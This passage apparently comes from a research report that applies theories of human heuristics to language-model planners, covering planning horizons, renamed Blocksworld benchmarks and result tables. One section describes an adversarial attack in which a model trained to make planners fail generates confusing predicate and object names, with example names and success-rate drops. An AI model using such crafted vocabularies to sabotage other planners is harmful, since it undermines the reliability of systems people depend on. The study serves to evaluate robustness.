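To use take-the-best, people also need to know which cues are best. In defending the heuristic against an unfavourable experiment, Gigerenzer and Brighton calculate that even someone with a perfect memory would need at least 100 trials to learn that a cue with a validity of 0.70 is better than one with 0.69. The experiment allowed only 60. The criticism is fair, but it also makes it less plausible that people know the exact order of their cues outside the laboratory. The order may not matter much, however. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations, a version that tried the cues in random order averaged 64.7% correct,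 only 1.1 percentage points less than take-the-best.

A deeper worry is that the idea of fit could explain anything. A researcher can say that a heuristic matches the environment whenever it works and doesn't match whenever it fails. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, list many properties that affect how well simple rules perform, including predictability, sample size, the number of options, the weights of the cues and the correlations between them. A researcher who consults such a list only after a heuristic fails will probably find a property that seems to explain the failure.

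The remedy is to state the conditions under which a heuristic should work before looking at the results. The noncompensatory condition meets this standard because a researcher can calculate the weights before running the heuristic. So does the bias-variance argument that simple rules should do relatively well when samples are small and noisy. Take-the-best unexpectedly lost in the artificial environment, which shows that careful tests can contradict the theory's predictions. But saying after a failure that "the heuristic didn't suit the task" explains nothing unless the researcher names a property that someone could have measured beforehand.

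The philosopher Kim Sterelny did specify an environment in advance, arguing that simple rules should fail against intelligent opponents who respond to them. On this view, catching a liar is a very different problem from catching a ball. Hertwig and colleagues reply that opponents make the world less predictable, and that unpredictability tends to favour simple rules. The standard solution in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, is optimal only if the opponent also plays it. Someone who can't predict the opponent may do well by choosing the action with the best average result over everything the opponent could do. This answers Sterelny's objection for a single encounter with a stranger, but is less convincing for repeated encounters, in which the opponent can discover the rule and exploit it.

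### How much the two sides disagree

In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argue that the core claims of the two sides are compatible. One side claims that people make systematic errors on many problems because they use heuristics. The other claims that people have simple methods that work well on the problems and kinds of information they suit. The dispute seems larger than it is because each side sometimes made stronger claims than its evidence warranted.

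The original texts largely support this. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that heuristics are generally "quite useful", and Gigerenzer and Brighton write that take-the-best is not useful in every situation. In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky described their remaining disagreement with Gigerenzer over confidence and frequency as normative rather than descriptive. They thought that people's confidence should match how often they are right, and that Gigerenzer was unwilling to apply any such standard.

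At least one disagreement, however, is about facts. Heuristics are often justified as giving up some accuracy to save effort, a view that resource rationality develops. Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that a simple rule can be more accurate even when information and computation cost nothing. The tests on real data sets support their claim when examples are few and the data are noisy. When the answer follows exactly from the information given, as in the Linda problem, there is no noise to protect against, so ignoring relevant information can only reduce accuracy.

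## What the dispute predicts for learned planners

A Blocksworld problem gives the planner every fact it needs, and in that respect planning resembles the Linda problem more than the German cities. The problem contains no noise for a simple rule to protect against, but a learned planner may add its own, because it has to predict what its actions will do and its predictions can be wrong.

Psychologists developed both sides of the dispute to explain human judgment, and applying them to language models that write plans is mostly inference. The results below on human planning, planning horizons and language models are published findings, but the mapping from judgment to planning and the table of predictions are inferred from them.

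### From judgment to planning

Researchers studying learned planners can mostly avoid the dispute over what counts as a mistake, because a program can run a plan and check whether it reaches the goal. Psychologists had no such check for the Linda problem, so they could argue for years about whether people who got it "wrong" had made a mistake. People can still disagree about how short a plan needs to be, but researchers can settle that by specifying it in the task beforehand.

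The right response is less clear in conversation than in planning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) applies ecological rationality to questions that contain a small factual mistake, and discusses whether a model should correct the mistake or go along with the conversation. It describes such trick questions as a "hostile" test environment. This defense does not extend to planning errors, because an illegal move ruins a plan however naturally it reads.

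The dispute over which problems are representative does apply to learned planners, but applying it requires defining the planner's environment. For a network, the obvious candidate is the training distribution. A cue's validity is then how often it indicated the right action in training. If the goals in most training problems could be met in any order, "this move meets a goal" would be a highly valid cue, and the Sussman anomaly would be an exception. A test of only such exceptions would have the same strengths and limits as Tversky and Kahneman's test with five consonants.

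Some evidence suggests that networks do absorb the statistics of their environment in this way. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent about 10,000 realistic problems in which one quantity predicts another, such as calories and weight. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, mostly rising. A network trained on these problems then learned rising lines better than falling ones (average squared errors of 0.53 and 0.93), as people do. It also predicted people's answers more closely than a similar network trained on problems that researchers designed by hand.

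In the training environment, expecting a rising line was usually right. A tester who used only falling lines would still find errors that all go in the same direction, and might call them a bias. Consistent errors are therefore not enough to settle the dispute without also knowing whether the rule behind them was a good one where the network learned it.

These were small networks trained on a prediction task. A language model has at least two training environments, the text it first learned to predict and the problems on which reinforcement learning later rewarded it. A cue that is valid in one may be useless in the other.

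The heuristics and biases programme contributes the idea of substituting an easy question for a hard one. A planner might replace "Which action is on a path to the goal?" with "Which action makes the most visible progress?" People do something similar. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes an experiment in which every move brought a gain or a loss, and the best route required accepting large losses for later gains. Participants considered several branches but "pruned" the unpromising ones. Someone who always prunes after a large loss will miss every good route that begins with one. An ecological rationality researcher would ask how often large losses lead to larger gains outside the laboratory.

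### Planning when thinking has a cost

If a planner has *K* options at each of *N* steps, there are *Kᴺ* possible sequences. Four options and ten steps give more than a million, so people have to limit their search. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe people doing this by looking only a few steps ahead, as well as by pruning. In one fast-paced task, participants preferred planning fewer steps ahead to calculating each step less precisely. Another proposal is that people plan to a certain depth and then rely on habit to judge what lies beyond it.

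Most of these proposals began as researchers' intuitions. Resource rationality tries to derive them by asking which strategy gives the best balance of result and cost of computation. It treats planning as a series of decisions in its own right, in which the planner chooses which future state to consider next and when to stop. The quantity to maximise is

net value = value of the chosen plan − λ × (number of states considered),

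where λ is the cost of considering one state.

Suppose one route is worth 5 points and another has a single unknown reward, equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10. Without looking, the planner should take the known route. If it looks, it will switch only if it finds a 10, so the expected result is (5 + 5 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 6.25. Looking therefore adds 1.25 points, and the planner should look only if λ is less than that. If the known route were worth 10, looking could never change the decision, so it would be wasted whatever the value of λ.

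Researchers can't observe which states a person is considering, but Kuperwajs and colleagues point to experiments that make the steps of planning visible. In one such task, participants guided a cartoon spider along a web for three moves and collected gains or losses of 5 or 10 points. The values stayed hidden until participants clicked on them, and each click required a three-second wait. The optimal strategy resembles best-first search, which extends the path that looks best so far. Participants did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

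The researchers then changed where the large gains and losses could appear. When they could appear only in the first state on each path, the best strategy was close to checking all the first states before going further. When they could appear only in the last state, it was better to follow one path to its end before trying another. Participants adapted their clicking to each environment, which no single fixed rule would predict.

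Participants didn't fully match the optimal strategy. When they could click anywhere, and starting near the spider had no advantage, they still tended to work forwards. In 92.4% of clicks they chose a state whose predecessor they had already revealed, against 75.5% for the optimal strategy. The task also kept the revealed values on the screen and gave participants practice with immediate feedback, so it is better evidence that people can adapt their planning than that they usually do.

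People also save effort when they judge a game they have never played. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, observe that people may be able to tell whether a game is likely to be fair or fun just from hearing its rules. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, later studied 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. About 20 people estimated how each game would turn out before anyone had played it. The researchers compared these estimates with those of programs that simulate games. One program, the Intuitive Gamer, plays by simple heuristics, much as a novice does, while another searches about five moves deep.

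For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. People's average estimates explained 62% of the variation in these results, the Intuitive Gamer's 69% and the deeper program's 87%. The Intuitive Gamer's quick, shallow simulation is therefore roughly as accurate as people, and deeper search is more accurate than either. On a resource-rational account, a rough answer is good enough for deciding whether a game is worth learning. That is plausible, but these figures measure only accuracy, and supporting the account would also require measuring how much more computation the extra accuracy takes.

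### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

On a resource-rational account, a planner looks only a few steps ahead to save effort. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a short horizon can give better decisions even when there is no need to save computation.

The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It estimates them from *n* observations of every action in every state, then finds the policy (a choice of action for each state) that would be best if the estimates were exact. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards. The planning horizon is roughly *H* = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.9 means 10 steps and 0.99 means 100. The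 task fixes the true discount factor, γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a smaller one.

The planning loss is the difference between the value of the agent's policy and that of the best policy, taken in the state where the difference is largest. Both values use the true probabilities and γ_eval. For known, non-negative rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √[ (1/2*n*) × log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) ].

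R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the chosen γ, depending on the transition probabilities.

Written in terms of horizons, the bound has two parts. The first equals R_max × (H_eval − *H*), where H_eval is the true horizon. This is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which the agent would incur even with perfect knowledge, and it shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. The second part comes from errors in the estimated probabilities. It contains 2*H*², so it grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon, but it shrinks with more data.

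The number of candidate policies also depends on the horizon. An agent with γ = 0 takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if there are no ties, only one policy is possible whatever the data. As γ rises, the number of candidates never falls, and with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A small sample can therefore mislead a far-sighted agent in more ways, which Jiang and colleagues compare to overfitting. Short-sightedness corresponds to bias in the bias-variance formula, and sensitivity to the sample corresponds to variance. The match is loose because the two parts add up to an upper bound on the loss, not the loss itself.

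The bound is also very loose. If γ_eval is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 × R_max, and for an agent planning with γ = 0.9 the first term alone is 90 × R_max. The bound is useful for predicting the direction in which the best horizon moves as data increases. If the number of candidate policies stayed the same, the horizon with the lowest bound would grow with the square root of *n*, so doubling the horizon would take four times as much data.

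Experiments provide the stronger evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes with 10 states, 2 actions and a γ_eval of 0.99. The agent learned each one from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. No single horizon was always best, but the agent could choose a good one by testing its policies on held-out data.

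In a further experiment, a search program had an accurate simulator but could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures. The program earned the most at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A planner with an exact model of the rules can therefore do worse by looking further ahead if it samples too few futures.

When the model is accurate and the planning is exhaustive, a short horizon can only lose value. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examine which properties of the rewards and transitions keep that loss small. A planner also doesn't need the same horizon in every state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon according to how much error accumulates in the model's predictions around each state, and this made learning considerably more efficient.

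A language model that plans in writing has to predict each state from the one before. On ACPBench Hard, o1-preview gave the correct effects of an action 89% of the time. If a planner made independent errors at that rate, it would still have the right state after five actions in 56% of cases and after ten in 31%. Giving little weight to the end of a ten-move line would then be reasonable. This may help explain the myopic choices in four-in-a-row, but only if those models predicted later positions badly. If they predicted them well, ignoring the deeper lines would be a weakness. A researcher could test this by comparing how accurately each model predicts later positions with how much weight it gives them.

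### What each account predicts

A simple calculation shows why reversing a cue is such an informative test. Suppose a planner must choose between two actions. It works out the answer correctly on a share *s* of problems and follows a cue on the rest. If the cue is right in a share *v* of the test problems, whichever method the planner uses, then

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *v*.

When *v* is 0.9, a planner that always follows the cue scores 90% and one that searches half the time scores 95%, a difference an experimenter could easily miss. If the experimenter reverses the cue so that *v* is 0.1, the scores are 10% and 55%. A planner that always searches scores 100% in both cases. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained with planted cues behaved much like the planner that always follows the cue.

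| Test | Heuristics and biases | Ecological rationality | Resource rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | Errors lean towards the most salient option | Few errors, mostly where a valid cue has exceptions | Errors where avoiding them would cost more than it gains |
| Irrelevant features change | Choices shift if something else becomes salient | Little loss | Little loss, and no extra effort |
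| A cue becomes less valid | The planner keeps following it if it is salient | Accuracy falls with validity | Effort rises if checking now pays |
| A cue is reversed | Worse than chance if the cue is salient | Worse than chance if the cue was valid in training | Worse than chance only if checking costs too much |
| More search | Usually corrects the shortcut | Can hurt if predictions are poor or samples few | Helps until the gain no longer covers the cost |

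All three accounts allow for failure on misleading problems, so a benchmark of trick questions can't distinguish between them. Problems in which the most salient feature is not a valid cue to the right move are more informative. An experimenter could make one block prominent in the description, for instance by mentioning it first and often, when prominence was unrelated to the right move in training. Heuristics and biases predicts that the planner will favour that block anyway, while ecological rationality predicts that it will follow a less noticeable cue that was reliable in training. The experimenter would need a separate measure of salience, as Kahneman and Tversky had for resemblance, because otherwise any feature the planner followed could count as salient after the fact.

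The heuristics and biases account would lose support if a planner made only scattered errors on ordinary problems, or if its errors came only from cues that had been valid in training. Ecological rationality would lose support if a planner consistently followed cues that had never been valid, if changing features that carried no information in training caused large losses, or if deeper search kept helping planners whose predictions were poor. The last possibility is best tested in search algorithms that use learned estimates, because an experimenter can vary the amount of search directly. Resource rationality requires a planner to adjust its effort to the resources computation uses and the benefits it brings, so it would fail if the planner's strategy stayed the same when computation used fewer resources or mistakes did more harm.

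### Shortcuts that save no effort

People may use heuristics because thinking is tiring or slow, but that doesn't apply to a network within a forward pass. For an input of a given length, an ordinary transformer does the same amount of computation whether it copies a node name or traces a path back from the goal. In the experiments on star graphs and planted cues, the networks learned shortcuts because the shortcuts were easier to learn, and using them saved no computation. Resource rationality can explain such a shortcut only indirectly, as the best a network of limited size could learn from limited training.

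Reasoning traces are different, because each extra token takes time and costs money. Resource rationality could apply to them directly if training rewarded short traces as well as right answers, since rewarding right answers alone would do little to discourage long traces.

The names of the blocks are irrelevant to the solution, but they may still have been useful in training. If text that mentions "stacking blocks" nearly always assumes that only a clear block can move, the wording is a valid cue to the rules. A planner that relies on this wording and fails on nonsense names has lost a cue that used to work. Ecological rationality predicts little loss only from changing features that were uninformative in training as well as irrelevant to the solution.

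This prediction could easily become an excuse. After any failure, a defender could suggest that the missing feature must have been a valid cue in training. Few outsiders can check, because the developers of leading models don't publish their full training data. The prediction is much easier to test in small networks, where an experimenter can generate and count the training problems.

### Early applications to language models

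Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, distinguish two ways a language model might come to use heuristics. It might learn in training when a shortcut is good enough, which they call instrumental use. Or it might pick up human shortcuts from text and apply them whether or not they suit the task, which they call mimetic absorption. In this report's terms, an instrumental shortcut fits resource rationality, while an absorbed one could produce human-like errors on ordinary problems.

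In one test for absorbed heuristics, a language model answered variants of the Linda problem, with 100 trials of each. When only Linda's name was changed, the model never made the classic error. It was then shown a paragraph about some interest and asked whether the writer was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have both that occupation and the interest. It chose the second option, which can't be more probable, in 73% of trials. In a version that asked who had written the paragraph, this rose to 96%. The model changed its answer when reminded that everyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one.

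The model evidently had some grasp of the rule but didn't apply it unprompted. Its perfect record on the Linda problem probably reflects how often that problem appears in text, so the question's familiar form was itself a valid cue to the right answer. Resemblance explains the errors well, but familiarity explains less than Mukherjee and Chang suggest. The error appeared in 58% of trials when the narrower option named GPT-3 as the writer and 54% when it named GPT-4, but never when it named GPT-2 or Google's Gemini, though both were fairly well known in 2024.

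Their evidence for instrumental use comes from a game in which players must reason about each other's reasoning over many rounds. The model calculated fully when the reasoning load was light and switched abruptly to simple rules when the load became heavy. A model that allocated its effort sensibly would behave this way, but so might one that had reached the limit of what it could calculate.

Reasoning traces measure effort more directly, because researchers can count the tokens. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares token counts with the time people took on the same items. Even after correcting for item length, since longer items take longer to read, GPT-OSS-120B wrote more on the items that took people longer. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used invented words and found a similar link for OpenAI's o4-mini, but no general correspondence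 across models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that giving two GPT-OSS models a larger reasoning budget didn't change how closely their effort tracked people's.

Even a strong correlation would show only that models write more on hard problems, but resource rationality predicts that they write more where the benefit justifies the extra computation. In the board-game study, Collins and colleagues found that the number of tokens the reasoning models used varied greatly and unpredictably between games and questions. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort settings often add cost for small gains in accuracy.

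Extra effort can still be worthwhile. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. But the user or developer chooses that setting, so the model only partly controls the trade-off between token use and accuracy.

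A proper test would measure how much extra tokens improve accuracy on each problem, then check whether the model, when it sets its own trace length, uses more tokens where the improvement is largest. A resource-rational planner should stop early on problems it would fail at any trace length. If a model wrote its longest traces on those problems, its trace length would be tracking difficulty rather than the benefit of extra tokens.

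## When names are changed but the problem is not

The simplest surface change is to rename everything in a planning problem. Here is the Blocksworld action of moving a block onto another block, with random strings in place of the words:

```
(:action qzv
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to - wub)
  :precondition (and (fep ?x) (jom ?x ?from) (fep ?to)
                     (not (= ?x ?to)))
  :effect (and (jom ?x ?to) (fep ?from)
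               (not (jom ?x ?from)) (not (fep ?to))))
```

In the renamed problems, "jom" means that one block is on another, and "fep" means that a block is clear. The new names make no difference to a search program. If a language model solves fewer problems after the renaming, it was relying on the original names in some way.

A model that does equally well after the renaming isn't necessarily searching, because many shortcuts don't depend on names. Putting every block on the table first works just as well when the blocks are called wubs. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the model can't search, either. Using random strings as names makes the rules harder to keep straight, and a model that misreads the rules will search the wrong problem.

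### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

The test became well known through PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues developed from 2022 onwards. Its renamed version of Blocksworld is called Mystery Blocksworld. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes the replacement names as abstract symbols, but its examples, "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", are ordinary English words. A model therefore has to work without the helpful words and also ignore the meanings of the new ones.

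Early language models failed almost completely on renamed problems. In 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported that progress on PlanBench had been surprisingly slow until OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors but was still far from solving the whole benchmark. Such reasoning models also did better on the renamed problems, which was the first sign that the earlier failures were not inherent to language models.

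PlanBench has become less informative as models have improved. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The Mystery vocabulary is also public, so newer models may have been trained on it.

### Random names on harder problems

Corrêa and colleagues avoided both weaknesses. In the revised version of their study, they generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The researchers then replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string and repeated the test.

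| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (search program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu was the best of the three search programs, each of which had 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it when the tasks used ordinary names and came within three tasks of it when the names were random. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both came out in 2025, but GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks and GPT-5 solved 152. Older results on renamed problems are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

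Every model that solved any tasks solved fewer once the names were changed, so all of them relied on names to some extent. Planning ability alone doesn't explain the size of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved far fewer ordinary tasks than GPT-5 but lost a much smaller share of those it solved.

Small differences within a single domain mean little, because each model had only one attempt per task. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks. The large losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are much harder to explain by chance.

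The number of solved tasks also understates how much the original names helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially longer reasoning traces for the renamed tasks, and some traces reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. On the resource-rational account, an irrelevant change should require no extra effort. The original names were irrelevant to the solution, but they had evidently made the rules easier for the model to interpret.

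### Recognising the domain

A model could do well on renamed problems by recognising the originals. A puzzle in which something moves around a grid and pushes other things onto marked squares is recognisably Sokoban, whatever its parts are called. Corrêa and colleagues checked the traces of Gemini 3.1 Pro for signs of such recognition. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (delivering packages) and Floortile (robots painting a floor). It never identified the other four domains, which were Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies), Miconic (running a lift), Rovers (exploring a planet) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts).

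The model lost seven tasks both in the domains it recognised, going from 104 to 97, and in those it didn't, going from 141 to 134. If recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse in the unrecognised domains. So it can plan in a domain without naming it, and recall of famous puzzles can't be the whole explanation.

Recognition may still have helped in the four domains where it happened. The other models' results, grouped the same way, give some reason to think so.

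| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the first group and 17% in the second. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Familiar names may be especially useful in the first group because they suggest a known strategy, which Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recovered by identifying the puzzle. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were already weaker in the first group with ordinary names, solving 41% and 28% of the tasks, so any added difficulty might have had a larger effect there. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

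There are two further reasons for caution. A trace that never mentions Spanner doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise it, because a trace may not contain everything that influenced the answer. Also, 84 of the 134 renamed tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved in the unrecognised group came from Childsnack and Spanner. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as these two. A model could find a routine that works there, such as collecting the spanners before going to the nuts, and apply it whatever names are used.

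In Blocksworld, too, Gemini often follows a simple rule, putting every block on the table first, which needs very little search. The renaming test therefore shows only that most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success does not depend on the original names. It does not show whether the model searches or applies rules about the structure of each domain. Testing it on newly invented domains would at least rule out the possibility that it recognizes a familiar domain.

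### Unrelated names and misleading names

Replacement names can be unhelpful in different ways. The examples below are invented for illustration.

| Original name | Random string | Unrelated word | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | fep | winter | covered |
| pick-up | qzv | forgive | put-down |

A planner that works only from the preconditions and effects will treat all three kinds alike. A planner that guesses from the words loses a cue when a name is a random string, but a misleading word gives it a wrong cue. It should therefore do worse with misleading names than with random ones, just as the networks with planted cues followed those cues and answered wrongly once the cues stopped working.

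Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, came closest to making this comparison. They tested four reasoning models from 2025 on Blocksworld problems with up to five blocks and on two simple tasks in a small grid world. They replaced the names in three ways: with random English words, with names that a small language model produced when asked to be deceptive, and with names from a version of that model trained to make planners fail. The table gives the percentage of Blocksworld problems the models solved in a single attempt.

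| Model | Original names | Random words | "Deceptive" names | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91 | 28 | 48 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 21 | 41 | 12 |

Random words greatly reduced the models' performance, even though these problems are tiny compared with those in the competition domains. But three of the four models did better with names meant to be deceptive than with random words, and DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with both. In one grid task, walking up to a particular object, the order was mostly reversed. Only Qwen3-Next did better with the deceptive names, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% of the problems with random words but 57% with deceptive names.

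One possible reason is that the small model wasn't very good at choosing misleading names. It had the original task description when it chose each name, so some names may have kept a useful connection to the originals. Whatever the reason, these results don't show that misleading words are reliably worse than unrelated ones.

The trained attack lowered success rates much more. On the other grid task, unlocking a door, it reduced DeepSeek-R1's success from 83% to 14%. During training, the attack model earned a reward whenever its names made the planner, DeepSeek-V3.2, fail, and a smaller bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. That bonus favours unrelated names over misleading ones, because "put-down" is close in meaning to "pick-up" even though it is the opposite action.

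In one Blocksworld example, the predicate for one block being on another became "suddenlyfurnacesundermine", and two of the blocks became "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically". These names don't hint at a wrong move, but they share fragments, so a reader could easily mix them up. Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. In the object-finding task, the vocabularies on which DeepSeek-R1 usually failed had shorter names on average (11 characters) than those on which it usually succeeded (16).

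The trained attack therefore shows how badly a model can do when someone searches for names that confuse it, but not how often unfamiliar names would cause such failures in ordinary use. It also doesn't cleanly test the effect of names with misleading meanings. Swapping the names of two opposite actions would be a much simpler test of that.

### What goes wrong after renaming

Obadinma and Zhu also tested whether the models could work out what the strange names meant. They had a model translate the attack vocabulary into common-sense names and then solve the problems again using those names. In the object-finding task, o4-mini recovered 82% of the meanings, and its success rate rose from 60% to 98%. It could interpret the vocabulary but hadn't done so effectively while planning.

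In Blocksworld, o4-mini recovered only 49% of the meanings, and its success rate rose from 40% to 64%, compared with 92% with the original names. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 33% to 55%. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the models innately understand the renamed domains, but this fits the object-finding results better than the Blocksworld results. The translated names may also have helped because they were shorter and easier to tell apart.

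In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 correctly determined that its first action was impossible because it required one block to be on another, and the block wasn't there. The model then considered whether it had misunderstood the objects or whether the order of the two names mattered. Instead of looking for another plan, it gave the same one with a justification that contradicted its earlier reasoning.

More attempts can recover much of the lost performance. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that its plan had failed and letting it try again, for up to three attempts in total, raised its success rate against the trained attack in Blocksworld from 33% to 76%. o4-mini's rate rose only from 40% to 44%. For DeepSeek-R1 at least, a single failed attempt at a renamed problem is weak evidence that the model cannot solve it.

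In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates of Blocksworld in stages, leaving every state, action and shortest plan as it was. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every predicate had a new name. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that were impossible in the current state.

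These problems were short, with solutions of at most 12 steps. Mistakes about single actions are errors in what Huang and colleagues called operational reasoning, not failures to look ahead, so a large drop in performance after renaming may reveal little about a model's ability to search.

The study also shows why structure alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem will be for a language model. Debnath and colleagues estimated the length of the shortest plan with a standard heuristic function, which ignores the facts that actions delete. Its estimates ranked problems almost equally well in Blocksworld and in a renamed version (correlations of 0.89 and 0.92). Someone who used such estimates to choose between a language model and a search program for each problem would not learn from them that unfamiliar names make the language model less reliable.

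### Training without familiar names

If familiar names provide a shortcut, removing them during training might force a network to learn something more general. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* with Qwen3 1.7B, a small language model. They first trained it on 40,000 problems from ten domains, with the ordinary names. It solved 82.9% of new problems from those domains but none of the 500 problems from two unseen domains.

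They then trained another copy, gradually replacing the names with labels such as "a_0" and "p_3". Each problem had its own labels, so "a_0" could be a different action each time. The network therefore has to use the rules in every problem, whereas with ordinary names it can learn once what "unstack" does and barely use the rules after that.

The network's success on the familiar domains dropped sharply, which suggests that it had been relying on names that kept the same meaning across problems. It still solved nothing in the two unseen domains, so removing the shortcut did not lead this network to learn how to use an unfamiliar set of rules.

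Belcamino and colleagues also removed the timestamps and brackets from the written plans, leaving the actions, their order and the meaning of the words unchanged. This also lowered performance considerably. A drop after a surface change can therefore come from the form of the text as well as from the loss of common-sense cues in the words, particularly in a model this small.

### A block number the network had never seen

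The planner in *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) is a transformer with about 25 million parameters. It was trained from scratch on Blocksworld problems, so it had no common-sense knowledge of blocks to lose when names are changed. At each step, it takes the current arrangement and the goal as input, then outputs one move and the resulting arrangement. A program feeds the new arrangement back to it without the earlier steps. The training examples follow the usual strategy of taking all the blocks down before building the goal tower.

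Trained on 500 problems for each size from 5 to 40 blocks, the network solved every test problem in that range. Futuhi and Sturtevant also tested it on all 40,320 possible starting orders of eight blocks, and it solved them all. It had seen only 500 problems of that size, so it must have learned a procedure that works for any arrangement rather than memorised the answers.

Yet the procedure fails if one block's number is replaced with one that never appeared in training. A search program would treat block 57 like any other block, but this network has not learned what an unseen number means. It had learned to ignore the arrangement of the blocks but not their identity, which a test that only reshuffled familiar blocks would not have revealed.

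Ma and Sojoudi's proof avoids this problem because every node name appears in training. Large pretrained models have an advantage because their training data contains most fragments of text in many roles. Futuhi and Sturtevant suggest starting from such a model to improve performance outside the training range, though they have not yet tested this.

Renaming only the objects is a mild change for a pretrained model, since names like "A" and "B" carry little information about blocks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses random object names in Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper. But its Blocksworld rules keep words such as "clear", "stack" and "holding", so an agent could pass while relying on what those words mean.

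## When problems become longer, larger or less typical

The rule of putting every block on the table before building the goal towers fails when the table is small, but on a large table it works as well for four hundred blocks as for four. If a language model follows this rule on a large table and still fails, something other than the rule caused the failure. The model may have made a mistake in one of several hundred moves, such as moving a block that still had another on top, or it may have run out of room to write the plan.

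Broken shortcuts, slips and output limits all lower a benchmark score, but where a plan first goes wrong often shows which one caused the failure. A broken shortcut leads to the same mistake wherever the same structure appears, even in short problems. Slips can happen at any step, so they are more likely in longer plans. A plan that hits the output limit is correct until it stops.

### How small errors add up

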